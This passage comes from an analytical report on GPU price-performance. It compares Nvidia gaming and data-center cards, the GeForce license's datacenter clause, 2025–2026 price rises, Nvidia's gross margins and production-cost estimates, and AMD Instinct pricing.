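|---|---|---|
| Card only | 6.3x | 3.1x |
| Plus four years of electricity | 3.7x | 1.8x |
| Plus $1,250 for the server | 2.7x | 1.4x |

For the newest pair, the gaming card's advantage in FLOP per dollar falls to 1.4x, and it would shrink further after counting the costs of cooling, networking and the engineering needed to make six times as many cards work together. An AI lab that buys GB200s at launch prices is therefore not overpaying by much, though labs that bought H100s in 2022 and 2023 paid a bigger premium.

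### What the GeForce license says

Nvidia also limits where customers may use its gaming cards, through the license for the driver (the software that lets a computer use the GPU) rather than through the sale of the card itself. Under clause 2.8 of the license dated February 25, 2025, software for GeForce cards and the related Titan cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment" and may be used only on GeForce or Titan hardware the user owns. Clause 2.7 bars users from providing commercial hosting services with the driver unless the agreement expressly allows it.

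Both clauses would therefore apply to a cloud company that rented out RTX 5090s. Its customers would also have a problem, because they wouldn't own the cards. Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses the license and has to stop using the driver and destroy all copies of it. The buyer would still own the card, but it would be of little use for AI without Nvidia's software.

The agreement doesn't define "datacenter". A room of gaming PCs at a university could arguably count as one, and the text doesn't settle it.

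The ban is older than the 2025 wording. An earlier GeForce license, still on NVIDIA's Singapore site, has the same rule but makes an exception for "blockchain processing", meaning cryptocurrency mining, which the 2025 version does not. In Launchpad's *Wrong license information for NVidia proprietary driver*, a user with a GeForce GTX 1080 in a server at the hosting company Hetzner quoted the ban and its exception from the license for driver 384.98, released in late 2017. The user also pointed out that the license for Tesla, NVIDIA's data-center line, had no such clause. A separate license for data-center drivers, from NVIDIA (2018), expressly covers drivers that a cloud provider includes in a virtual machine.

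### Price discrimination or different products?

Price discrimination means charging groups of buyers different prices for the same or nearly the same thing when the difference doesn't reflect cost. Student discounts are a familiar example. A seller can do this only if it has some power over prices, can tell the groups apart, and can stop the high-paying group from buying at the low price.

Suppose 1,000 gamers would pay up to $2,000 for a GPU, 100 AI companies would pay up to $30,000, and each GPU costs $1,000 to make.

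| Pricing | GPUs sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| One price of $2,000 | 1,100 | $1.1 million |
| One price of $30,000 | 100 | $2.9 million |
| $2,000 for gamers, $30,000 for companies | 1,100 | $3.9 million |

The maker earns most by charging gamers and companies different prices. If it had to choose one price, it would choose $30,000 and gamers would get nothing, so price discrimination can help the group that pays less. But the maker can charge two prices only while companies can't buy the gamers' version. It can block those purchases with a contract, or by leaving out features that only companies need.

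Nvidia's license keeps cloud companies from using GeForce cards, and the cards' lack of NVLink makes them worse for large training runs. The license suggests that the cards would otherwise be usable in data centers, since Nvidia would not need to prohibit unsuitable ones.

The RTX 4090 and the H100 also use similar chips, which TSMC makes on the same process with about 76 billion and 80 billion transistors, respectively. The H100 cost 19 times as much. Its memory and packaging add cost, but far less than the $28,400 price difference.

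The H100 has larger tensor cores, more FP64 units and NVLink, while the RTX 4090 uses some of its transistors for graphics. A lab training a model on thousands of GPUs would probably choose the H100 even if Nvidia dropped the license clause against using GeForce drivers in data centers, because the slower links between RTX 4090s would limit training speed.

For work that fits on one card, such as running a compressed model, consumer and data-center GPUs are close substitutes, and most of the price difference is price discrimination. For large training runs, they are not close substitutes, and most of the gaming card's advantage in FLOP/s per dollar disappears. Price discrimination also seems to explain less of the gap than it did in 2022, since the FP16 gap has halved.

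### Consumer prices in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia announced the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999, 25% more than the RTX 4090. It sold at that price only briefly, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). By November 2025, most other cards of the generation had fallen to their launch prices or slightly below, before a shortage of memory chips drove prices up.

The hardware site TechSpot (2026) tracks the lowest price for each card in stock in ten countries. These are its US prices:

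| Card | Memory | Launch | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $2,500 | $3,500 | $3,980 | $4,900 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $980 | $1,400 | $1,250 | $1,550 |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $400 | $500 | $570 | $730 |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $379 | $340 | $350 | $360 | $500 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | $599 | $580 | $700 | $690 | $750 |

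Across all cards and countries, prices rose 15% between November 2025 and February 2026, then barely changed until July, even though the price of DDR5, the main memory in PCs, had more than quadrupled in eight months. TechSpot (2026) explained in July that shops were still selling cards they had bought months earlier, and warned that new stock would cost more.

Graphics card prices rose 15% in the next month, according to TechSpot (2026), with GeForce cards up 19% and AMD's Radeon cards up 11%. Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics card prices climb* that prices in South Korea would rise by up to 30% from August, and attributed this to more expensive graphics memory and higher charges from TSMC. By the end of October, cards cost 35% more than three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). The same cards therefore delivered about 26%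 less speed per dollar than in the summer.

Memory explains the price increases of cheaper cards quite well. By August, the US prices of most 8 GB, 12 GB and 16 GB GeForce cards had risen by $15 to $21 per gigabyte of memory since launch. The RTX 5080's price had risen by nearly twice that per gigabyte. At $21 per gigabyte, the price of the 32 GB RTX 5090 would have risen by about $670, but it had risen by $2,900.

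The rest of the RTX 5090's increase probably comes from scarce supply and AI buyers. TechSpot noted in July that Nvidia's RTX Pro 4500, a workstation card with the same 32 GB of memory and a slower processor, cost around $3,100, less than the RTX 5090. The separation between gamers and AI buyers is incomplete, because people who want to run AI models at home or in an office can buy a GeForce card without breaking the license, and they will pay more than gamers.

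Card makers have been raising prices too. The Next Web reported that Asus refused to supply an RTX 5090 that a customer had ordered through Nvidia's marketplace for $4,429, then listed the same model at $4,982. By September 1 the cheapest RTX 5090 in the US cost about $5,000, up from $2,250 a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). On November 15, RTX 5090 prices at the retailer Newegg started at $6,599 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, cited an unconfirmed report of further increases of up to $500.

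The effect on FLOP/s per dollar is large. The table uses the RTX 5090's lowest US price at each date and keeps the GB200 at $37,000:

| Date | Price | Billion FP32 operations per second per dollar | Billion FP16 operations per second per dollar | FP16 gap with the GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, January 2025 | $1,999 | 52.4 | 210 | 3.1x |
| November 2025 | $2,500 | 41.9 | 168 | 2.5x |
| February 2026 | $3,500 | 29.9 | 120 | 1.8x |
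| August 2026 | $4,900 | 21.4 | 86 | 1.3x |
| November 2026 | $6,599 | 15.9 | 63 | 0.9x |

At the November price, the RTX 5090 offers slightly less FP16 speed and memory per dollar than a GB200. It also offers slightly less FP32 speed per dollar than the GTX 1080 Ti did in March 2017, before adjusting for inflation. The GB200's price is an estimate from before the 2026 shortage. If data-center prices have also risen, the RTX 5090 would compare somewhat better with the GB200.

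A study that uses launch prices misses these changes and records 52.4 for every date. The 2017 cryptocurrency boom had a similar but smaller effect.

### How a mixed sample distorts a trend

Many studies of FLOP/s per dollar include both gaming and data-center GPUs. If the mix stays the same over time, the gap between the two types changes the level of the trend but not the estimated growth rate. If the mix changes, the estimated growth rate includes some of that gap.

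Suppose FLOP/s per dollar grows at the same rate β in both classes (on a natural log scale), gaming cards offer R times as much as data-center GPUs, and the data-center share of the sample rises by s a year. A log-linear fit through all the chips then has the slope

measured slope = β − s × ln R

Take true growth of 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years, and a ten-year sample in which the data-center share moves steadily between 20% and 80%:

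| Gap between the classes | Growth if the data-center share rises | Doubling time (years) | Growth if the data-center share falls | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 22% | 3.5 | 39% | 2.1 |
| 6x | 17% | 4.5 | 45% | 1.9 |
| 20x | 9% | 8.4 | 56% | 1.6 |

Across these cases, the doubling time ranges from 1.6 to 8.4 years solely because of which chips the researcher included. The distortion is largest in FP32, where the real gap is about 20x.

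The mix of consumer and data-center GPUs in a dataset can change without anyone choosing it. Epoch AI adds a chip to its hardware database if developers used it to train a notable model or if major cloud companies rent it out for machine learning, so the mix depends on which chips developers use. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, the model that started the deep learning boom, on two GeForce gaming cards. Later developers of large models mostly used data-center GPUs. That shift would make FP32 FLOP per dollar seem to improve more slowly than it did.

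Epoch AI's 2023 study may have the opposite problem and overstate growth. Its sample included at least two recent gaming cards, the RTX 4070 and the FP32 leader, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX. A few such cards at the end of a series can raise the fitted growth rate substantially. In a hypothetical sample of 30 data-center chips spread evenly over 13 years, with FP32 speed per dollar growing 26% a year, adding three gaming cards at the end with 20 times the FP32 speed per dollar raises the fitted rate to 39%, which happens to match the rate the study reported. The early gaming cards in the study's sample lower the fitted rate, so the size of the error is unclear.

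Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting each class of chip separately, as Del Sozzo and colleagues did by including only data-center GPUs. They can also fit one line with an extra term for the class, but that assumes the gap stays constant. The gap was roughly constant in FP16 over the five pairs, but it more than doubled in FP32, so a single FP32 growth rate would describe neither gaming cards nor data-center GPUs.

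## How Nvidia's gross margin comes between chip cost and buyers' FLOP per dollar

Production cost explains only a small part of the price gap between the H100 and the RTX 4090. Most of the rest comes from Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the goods sold. If the margin changes, buyers' FLOP/s per dollar changes too, even when the chip and its production cost stay the same.

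### The arithmetic

If the gross margin is m, production cost makes up the remaining 1 − m of the price. So:

price = cost / (1 − m)

FLOP/s per dollar of price = FLOP/s per dollar of production cost × (1 − m)

A chip that costs $4,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 60% gross margin and $16,000 at 75%. The price is 1.6 times as high at the larger margin, so buyers lose 0.68 of a doubling in FLOP per dollar (log₂ 1.6).

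If the margin takes six years to rise that far, the effect is the same as an 8% price increase every year. If FLOP/s per dollar of production cost grows 40% a year over that time, FLOP/s per dollar for buyers grows only about 29% a year (1.40/1.08 − 1).

At a fixed chip cost, an extra point of gross margin raises the price more when the margin is already high. Going from 60% to 65% raises the price by 14%, but going from 75% to 80% raises it by 25%.

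### Nvidia's reported margin since 2007

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. The table gives company-wide gross margins under standard US accounting rules (GAAP). They come from Nvidia's annual reports, except for the last row, which comes from its results for the quarter that ended in October 2026.

| Fiscal year | Gross margin | Revenue per dollar of cost |
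|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 45.6% | $1.84 |
| 2009 | 34.3% | $1.52 |
| 2010 | 35.4% | $1.55 |
| 2012 | 51.4% | $2.06 |
| 2016 | 56.1% | $2.28 |
| 2020 | 62.0% | $2.63 |
| 2022 | 64.9% | $2.85 |
| 2023 | 56.9% | $2.32 |
| 2024 | 72.7% | $3.66 |
| 2025 | 75.0% | $4.00 |
| 2026 | 71.1% | $3.46 |
| 2027, third quarter | 74.8% | $3.97 |

The dips in gross margin mostly come from one-time charges. In fiscal 2009, during the recession, Nvidia set aside $196 million to repair and replace failing laptop chips, which lowered its gross margin by nearly 6 points. In fiscal 2023 it recorded $2.17 billion of inventory charges, mainly because it had ordered more gaming and data-center chips than customers wanted. Without those charges, the margin would have been about 65%, the same as the year before.

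The margin then rose 16 points in fiscal 2024. About half of the increase came from the end of the inventory charges. The H100 was also very profitable, and data-center products grew from 39% of revenue in fiscal 2022 to 78% in fiscal 2024. If data-center products had earned a 75% margin in both years and everything else 58%, this shift alone would have raised the company's margin from 65% to 71%, without any price increases.

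Nvidia's gross margin peaked at 78.4% in the quarter ending in April 2024, when the H100 dominated sales, and fell to 73.0% by January 2025 as Blackwell arrived. Blackwell systems were more complex and cost more to make, and Nvidia wrote off some early chips because too few worked.

After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and parts it could no longer sell. The half-year figures in NVIDIA (2026) imply a gross margin of 60.5% for the quarter of the charge, or about 71% with the charge added back.

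These charges lowered Nvidia's margin in fiscal 2023 and early fiscal 2026 without making GPUs cheaper for buyers, so a chart of the margin could be misread as showing that buyers got a better deal in those periods.

The latest change is different because it comes from rising production costs. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter that ends in January 2027 (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026, a summary of its filing). Rubin has had a smoother start than Blackwell, bringing in $20 billion in the October quarter (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026) while the company's margin slipped only 0.2 points.

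### Why the company's margin is not the margin on a chip

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin averages everything it sells. From 2011 to 2017 it included royalties from Intel, which cost Nvidia almost nothing to earn. Gaming chips used to pull the average down, but they affect it much less now that data-center products make up 93% of revenue.

Racks are now the bigger problem in estimating margins. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that they combine processors, memory, networking and other parts with different cost structures. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's margins to be lower than on a bare chip, because most Blackwell revenue comes from larger assemblies that probably have lower margins.

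Nvidia's margin on a GPU can be higher than its margin on the whole sale. As a made-up example, suppose Nvidia sells a GPU for $37,000 that costs $6,400 to make, a margin of 83%. It also sells the buyer $10,000 of networking and other parts that cost $6,000, a margin of 40%. The whole sale brings in $47,000 and costs Nvidia $12,400, so its margin is 74%.

The margin for Nvidia's data-center business alone has the same problem. In October 2025, analysts expected that margin to be 74.0% in fiscal 2026 and 76.3% in fiscal 2027, according to S&P Global (2025). Both numbers are close to the company-wide margin and well below most estimates for single chips.

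The company-wide margin is an even worse guide to old data-center chips. The C870 of 2007 used the same chip as the GeForce 8800 GTX, a gaming card that launched at $599. If the gaming card earned the company's 46% margin, it cost about $330 to make. At $1,499, a C870 with the same production cost would have earned a 78% margin, or slightly less because of its extra memory. So Nvidia's margin on data-center GPUs may have been nearly as high in 2007 as it is now, even though the company-wide margin has since risen from 46% to 75%.

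If the gross margin on data-center chips had risen as much as Nvidia's overall gross margin, FP16 speed per dollar of production cost would have grown about 47% a year since 2007, compared with the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found at launch prices. Judging by the C870, the true difference is much smaller.

### What an H100 and a B200 cost to make

The most detailed public estimate of production cost is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. It covers the finished module but leaves out the server, research, software and networking.

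The GPU dies are a small part of the cost of making a B200. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer, the disc of silicon on which it prints the dies. A wafer has room for roughly 64 dies of 800 square millimeters. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440, and a B200 needs two.

Memory costs far more. The B200 has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory at around $15 per GB, or about $2,900. Packaging adds $1,100.

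Some finished packages fail their tests, and Nvidia can't recover the dies and memory inside them. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. At 80%, the failures add a quarter to the cost of the dies and memory, or about $950 per working GPU.

There is no equally detailed estimate for the H100, so the right-hand column below applies Epoch AI's wafer and memory prices to the H100's single die and 80 GB of memory. It assumes that everything else cost 50% to 100% as much as on the B200.

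| Part | B200 | H100 (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU dies | $900 | $450 |
| Memory | $2,900 | $1,200 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $1,300 to $2,600 for this row and the next |
| Failed packages, power parts, circuit board and assembly | $1,500 | |
| Total | $6,400 | $3,000 to $4,300 |

Two other estimates for the H100 fall in the same range. SemiAnalysis put the chip's gross margin above 85%, which implies a cost below $3,700 at the 2023 price it gave of about $24,000 per GPU. The investment bank Raymond James estimated a cost of $3,320 in 2023, according to press reports at the time. A cost of $3,500 is a reasonable middle value and gives a margin of 88% at a price of $30,000.

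The B200's cost is uncertain too. Setting the wafer, memory and failure assumptions all to their best or worst values gives a range of about $5,200 to $8,700, though they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. At prices from $30,000 to $40,000, the margin on the chip would be between 71% and 87%. Epoch AI's figure is about 80%.

These costs also predate the worst of the 2026 memory shortage. If the price of high-bandwidth memory doubled, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make, and its gross margin at a $37,000 selling price would fall from 83% to 73%.

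### FLOP/s per dollar at cost and at price

The next table compares FLOP/s per dollar of production cost with FLOP/s per dollar of price, in billions of dense FP16 operations per second. It uses the launch-price estimates given earlier. For Blackwell, it uses the speeds of the rack versions, which have the same silicon as the standalone chips.

The cost estimate for the GB300 starts from the B200's $6,400. The GB300's extra 96 GB of memory adds about $1,800, including memory lost in failed packages, and Epoch AI assumes that its packaging costs 25% to 40% more.

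| Chip | Cost | Price | Chip margin | FP16 per dollar of cost | FP16 per dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3,500 | $30,000 | 88% | 283 | 33.0 |
| GB200 | $6,400 | $37,000 | 83% | 391 | 67.6 |
| GB300 | $8,600 | $43,000 | 80% | 291 | 58.1 |

From the H100 to the GB200, FP16 speed per dollar doubled at the prices buyers paid but rose only 1.4x at production cost. Buyers got the rest of the improvement because Nvidia kept a smaller share of the price as margin.

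The GB300 delivers hardly any more FP16 speed per dollar of production cost than the H100. Nvidia spent most of the extra production cost on memory. The GB300's TPP, which counts its faster FP4 arithmetic, is 1.5x the H100's per dollar of production cost and 2.6x per dollar of purchase price.

Nvidia's accounts also suggest that FLOP per dollar improved less when measured by production cost than by price. The company's gross margin fell from 78.4% at the H100's peak to about 75% with Blackwell, so production cost rose from 21.6% of revenue to about 25%. If cost rose by the same proportion as a share of chip prices, FP16 speed per dollar of production cost improved about 1.8x from the H100 to the GB200. Adding up the cost of parts gives 1.4x, and using prices gives 2.0x.

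The cost estimates are uncertain enough that this could be wrong. Using the highest estimate for the H100 and the lowest for the B200, FLOP per dollar of chip cost improved 2.1x, slightly more than the gain buyers got. Most other combinations give a smaller improvement.

From the A100 to the H100, FLOP per dollar probably improved faster measured by manufacturing cost than by price. The price doubled, so this holds if the A100 cost more than $1,750 to make, half the H100's cost. The A100 had 40 GB of memory, worth about $600 at $15 per GB, and a die as large as the H100's made on an older, cheaper process. If its other parts cost as much as the H100's, the total was around $2,700. FP16 speed per dollar would then have risen about 2.4x at cost, compared with 1.6x at price.

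By these figures, FLOP per dollar rose 3.4x from the A100 to the GB200 when measured by production cost, and 3.2x when measured by price. The A100's production cost is little more than a guess, and a cost of $2,000 would lower the first gain to 2.5x. So there is no good evidence that FLOP per dollar has improved faster by production cost than by price since 2020. Nvidia's margin seems to have risen with the H100 and fallen back with Blackwell, which delayed part of the gain to buyers.

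### Scarcity, market power or payment for software

Scarcity is one explanation for why Nvidia can charge five or more times what a GPU costs to make. When buyers want more chips than TSMC and the memory makers can supply, the chips go to those willing to pay the most. Huang said in Nvidia's November 2025 results announcement that cloud GPUs were "sold out" (NVIDIA, 2025). If scarcity were the whole explanation, the margin should shrink as supply catches up.

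Nvidia's gross margin hasn't shrunk much so far. Revenue rose from $18.1 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2023 to $115.8 billion three years later, and the margin stayed between 72% and 79% throughout, apart from the quarter with the H20 charge. A shortage premium may have persisted because demand grew as fast as supply, but a premium that lasts through a sixfold increase in sales is not short-lived.

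The second explanation is market power, meaning that buyers have too few good alternatives to refuse Nvidia's price. SemiAnalysis described Nvidia's pricing power as "supreme" when the H100 was its main product. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have since narrowed the performance gap, but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's lead.

In August 2026, Nvidia told customers that prices would rise by more than 15% on systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Rubin and Blackwell chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Morganbesser (2026), in *Nvidia says it’s raising some prices more than 15%*, linked the increases to soaring memory costs.

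At a margin of 71.5%, the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast, production cost is 28.5% of the price. A 15% price increase would cover a 53% increase in cost. If costs stayed the same, it would bring the margin back to 75%. A company facing strong competition would find it hard to raise prices by more than its costs had gone up, but costs may well rise further in 2027, so this test isn't conclusive yet. For buyers, a 15% price increase means 13% fewer FLOP/s per dollar from the same system.

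The third explanation is that customers are paying for much more than the chip. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's advantage has always come from the systems, software and supply chain built around its chips, not from the chips themselves. Nvidia gives away most of its software, including CUDA and its AI libraries, so it has to recover the cost through GPU prices.

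Nvidia's gross margin doesn't subtract the cost of software and engineering, but that cost is much smaller than the margin. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development, or 7% of its revenue. Counting all of that as a production cost would lower the gross margin from 75% to 68%, and adding sales and administration would lower it to 66%.

Software still helps explain the margin, because a lab with years of CUDA code would have to spend time and money moving it to another chip and so will pay more to stay with Nvidia. This makes software a source of market power, so the software and market power explanations are largely the same. Together they fit the evidence better than scarcity alone, although the shortage has probably helped Nvidia keep its prices up.

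### What a lower margin would give buyers

The explanations matter for forecasts because a shortage could end within a few years, while customers' dependence on CUDA could last much longer. Either way, a fall in the margin would raise buyers' FLOP/s per dollar only once. The table starts from a 75% margin and holds production cost constant. The last column converts the gain into years of ordinary progress at 30% a year.

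| New margin | Gain in FLOP/s per dollar | Doublings | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2x | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 1.6x | 0.68 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0x | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 35%, as in fiscal 2010 | 2.6x | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0% | 4.0x | 2.0 | 5.3 |

Buyers could gain more on a bare chip, because its margin starts higher. At a 60% margin, a GB200 that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $16,000 instead of $37,000, and buyers would get 2.3 times as many FLOP/s per dollar. Google and Amazon already avoid most of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips.

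A falling margin would also distort measured trends, much as the arrival of tensor cores did. Suppose FLOP/s per dollar of production cost grows 30% a year for ten years while the margin falls from 75% to 60%. FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price would then grow 36% a year. Projecting that rate forward assumes that prices will keep falling relative to production cost at the same yearly rate, which would bring the margin to zero in about 20 more years.

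## AMD GPUs and other chips as a check on Nvidia's prices

AMD, Google, Amazon and others make chips for the same work as Nvidia's, so their prices can be used to check Nvidia's. AMD is the most useful comparison because, like Nvidia, it sells to anyone, has TSMC make its chips and uses high-bandwidth memory. If AMD's FLOP/s per dollar has grown about as fast as Nvidia's, the trend probably comes from technology they share. If AMD offers more FLOP/s per dollar and most buyers still choose Nvidia, they are paying partly for something that peak speed doesn't measure.

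AMD's prices aren't a fully independent check on Nvidia's, because AMD considers Nvidia's prices when setting its own. The two companies could show the same trend because AMD is following Nvidia's prices.

### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD sells its data-center GPUs under the name Instinct. The table uses AMD's specifications for the older chips and SemiAnalysis' for the newer ones. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X* lists the same FP8 speed, 2,615 TFLOPS, for the MI325X and the MI300X, and its *AMD Instinct MI355X* lists 10,066 TFLOPS in FP4. Prices through 2025 are Epoch AI's ranges, and the last column uses the middle of each range.

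| Chip | Year | Dense FP16 (TFLOPS) | TPP | Reported price | Billion FP16 operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI25 | 2017 | 24.6 | 394 | none | unknown |
| MI100 | 2020 | 185 | 2,954 | none | unknown |
| MI250X | 2021 | 383 | 6,128 | $8,000 to $12,000 | 38 |
| MI300X | 2023 | 1,307 | 20,920 | $10,000 to $15,000 | 105 |
| MI325X | 2024 | 1,307 | 20,920 | $10,000 to $20,000 | 87 |
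| MI355X | 2025 | 2,516 | 40,264 | $25,000 to $30,000 | 91 |
| MI455X | 2026 | about 10,000 | 160,000 | about $73,000, as a share of a rack | 137 |

The MI455X's FP16 speed assumes that it runs FP16 at half the speed of FP8, as AMD's earlier chips do.

The evidence for these prices is thin. Epoch AI took the MI250X's price from Massed Compute, a company that rents out GPUs. For the MI300X, it used Tom's Hardware and a Citi estimate that Microsoft paid about $10,000 per GPU. For the MI355X, it used Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. The MI325X has the widest price range because demand was weak and large buyers probably got discounts. Jensen Huang's sales figures can be used to roughly check Nvidia's average price, but AMD has disclosed only that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024, not how many GPUs it sold.

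The next table compares each AMD chip with its Nvidia competitor, at the prices used earlier. It compares the MI250X with an A100 at $12,500, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2022 and 2023. For the MI300X, it uses an H100 at its 2024 price of $28,000, because AMD sold most MI300Xs that year.

| AMD chip | Nvidia chip | AMD's advantage in FP16 per dollar | Range from AMD's price alone | AMD's advantage in TPP per dollar |
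|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X | A100 | 1.5x | 1.3x to 1.9x | 1.5x |
| MI300X | H100 | 3.0x | 2.5x to 3.7x | 3.0x |
| MI325X | GB200 | 1.3x | 1.0x to 1.9x | 1.3x |
| MI355X | GB300 | 1.6x | 1.4x to 1.7x | 1.05x |

AMD has offered more peak speed per dollar than Nvidia in every generation since 2021. The MI355X's lead almost disappears when speed is measured in total processing performance (TPP), because Nvidia's GB300 is unusually fast in FP4.

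AMD's and Nvidia's FP16 speed per dollar grew at similar rates. AMD's grew 28% a year from the MI250X in November 2021 to the MI355X in June 2025. Nvidia's grew 25% a year over nearly the same period, from an A100 at $12,500 to a GB300. This weakly supports the view that shared technology drives the trend, because AMD's rate could be anywhere from 17% to 38% within the reported price ranges. In TPP, Nvidia's rate rises to 40% while AMD's stays at 28%.

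All of AMD's growth also came from one step, the move from the MI250X to the MI300X, which nearly tripled FP16 speed per dollar. Speed per dollar has since fallen by about an eighth, because the price more than doubled while speed rose 1.9x. Part of that price increase came from AMD charging more for the same chip. According to GuruFocus' *AMD Hikes MI350 AI GPU Price by 70%*, AMD raised the price of the MI350, a slightly slower version of the MI355X, from $15,000 to $25,000. This cut the chip's speed per dollar by 40%, though its price was still below the $30,000 the article gave for a B200. Wccftech took the increase as a sign of strong demand.

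AMD's margin on these chips is unknown but can be roughly estimated from Nvidia chips with as much memory, the B200 for the MI300X and the GB300 for the MI355X. If each pair cost the same to make, about $6,400 and $8,600, AMD's gross margin rose from 49% on the MI300X to 69% on the MI355X. AMD's company-wide margin was 49% in 2024, and Nvidia's margin on a GB300 is about 80%. AMD therefore seems to have taken much of the technical gain between the two generations as higher margins.

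Ownership cost is a second measure of price. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates the hourly cost for a very large cloud company to own and run each chip, at July 2026 prices: $0.95 for the MI300X, $1.17 for the H100, $1.50 for the MI355X and $2.31 for the GB300. By this measure, the MI300X's advantage over the H100 in FP16 FLOP per dollar falls from 3.0x to 1.6x, while the MI355X's advantage over the GB300 stays at about 1.5x.

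### The MI455X and the price of a Helios rack

AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026. It sells the chip in Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs that competes with Nvidia's Rubin racks. AMD lists 40,000 TFLOPS in FP4 and 432 GB of memory per GPU. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives FP8 figures of 20,000 TFLOPS for the MI455X and 17,500 for Rubin.

AMD hasn't published a price for its Helios rack. TrendForce cites the research firm Futurum Group's estimate of $5 million to $5.5 million for Helios and $3.5 million to $4 million for Nvidia's Rubin rack. At the midpoints, Helios would deliver 274 billion FP8 operations per second per dollar, about 18% less than Rubin's 336 billion. AMD (2026) advertises up to 30% more inference output per dollar than the competition, which would be hard to achieve at those prices.

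AMD's largest buyers may pay almost nothing. OpenAI and Meta receive rights to AMD shares as they buy chips, and Shan and colleagues value these rights at up to about 105% of the purchase price. The full amount depends on AMD's share price reaching $600 and on the two companies buying enough. Counting the shares in full makes the net price slightly negative and FLOP/s per dollar meaningless, while leaving them out overstates what OpenAI and Meta pay. Anyone building a price series for AMD will have to choose one of these treatments or estimate a value in between.

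Shan and colleagues also point out that the MI455X's lead over Rubin in peak speed is small for a chip with so much more silicon. The MI455X contains 3,470 square millimeters of logic, part of it on TSMC's newest process. If AMD needs more silicon for each FLOP/s, it probably has higher production costs and can't undercut Nvidia indefinitely without accepting a lower margin.

### Nvidia, AMD and Intel in each number format

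Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the companies' hardware without prices. They took the fastest data-center GPU that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released in each year from 2017 to 2025 and set their peak speeds side by side. The winner depends on the format:

| Format | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Nvidia ahead 5.1x | AMD ahead 1.12x |
| FP32 | close | Nvidia ahead 7.15x |
| FP64 | not given | AMD ahead 62.9x |

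Nvidia's early lead in FP16 came from the V100's tensor cores. AMD added its equivalent, matrix cores, with the MI100 in 2020. In 2025, AMD's MI355X was faster than the standalone B300 but almost exactly as fast as the rack version.

The FP32 result compares two different number formats. The B300's figure is 1,125 TFLOPS in TF32, while the MI355X's is 157 TFLOPS in full FP32. On general-purpose cores, the MI355X is about twice as fast as the B300, so a developer who needs full FP32 is better off with AMD. The B300's 7.15x advantage applies only to programs that can use TF32.

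The MI355X reaches 79 TFLOPS in FP64, compared with only about 1.25 for the B300. At $27,500, the MI355X delivers 2.9 billion FP64 operations per second per dollar, about 2.6 times as many as an H100 at its 2023 price. AMD still designs chips for FP64 work, and its *AAI 2026* (2026) lists up to 288 TFLOPS for the MI430X. A physics laboratory that can move its code to AMD has therefore kept the past decade's gains in FP64 performance per dollar.

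Intel came closest to Nvidia in 2023, when its Max 1550 roughly matched the H100 in FP16, but its next data-center GPU fell far behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of Nvidia's continued lead to its CUDA software, which is more efficient and more widely supported than AMD's ROCm.

### Measured output per dollar

Judging by peak speed, AMD's chips should be the cheaper way to run AI models. SemiAnalysis tests this with an open benchmark, which *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced in October 2025. The benchmark runs the same models on each chip and divides the cost of owning the chip by the number of tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words) it produces. A chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, so SemiAnalysis reports the cost at several speeds, measured in tokens per second per user.

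In August 2026 the benchmark gained a test that replays 393 recordings of real AI coding sessions, in which an agent repeatedly rereads a long history and writes short replies (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). AMD and Nvidia both supply hardware and help tune the software, so they have some influence on the results, but neither company controls them.

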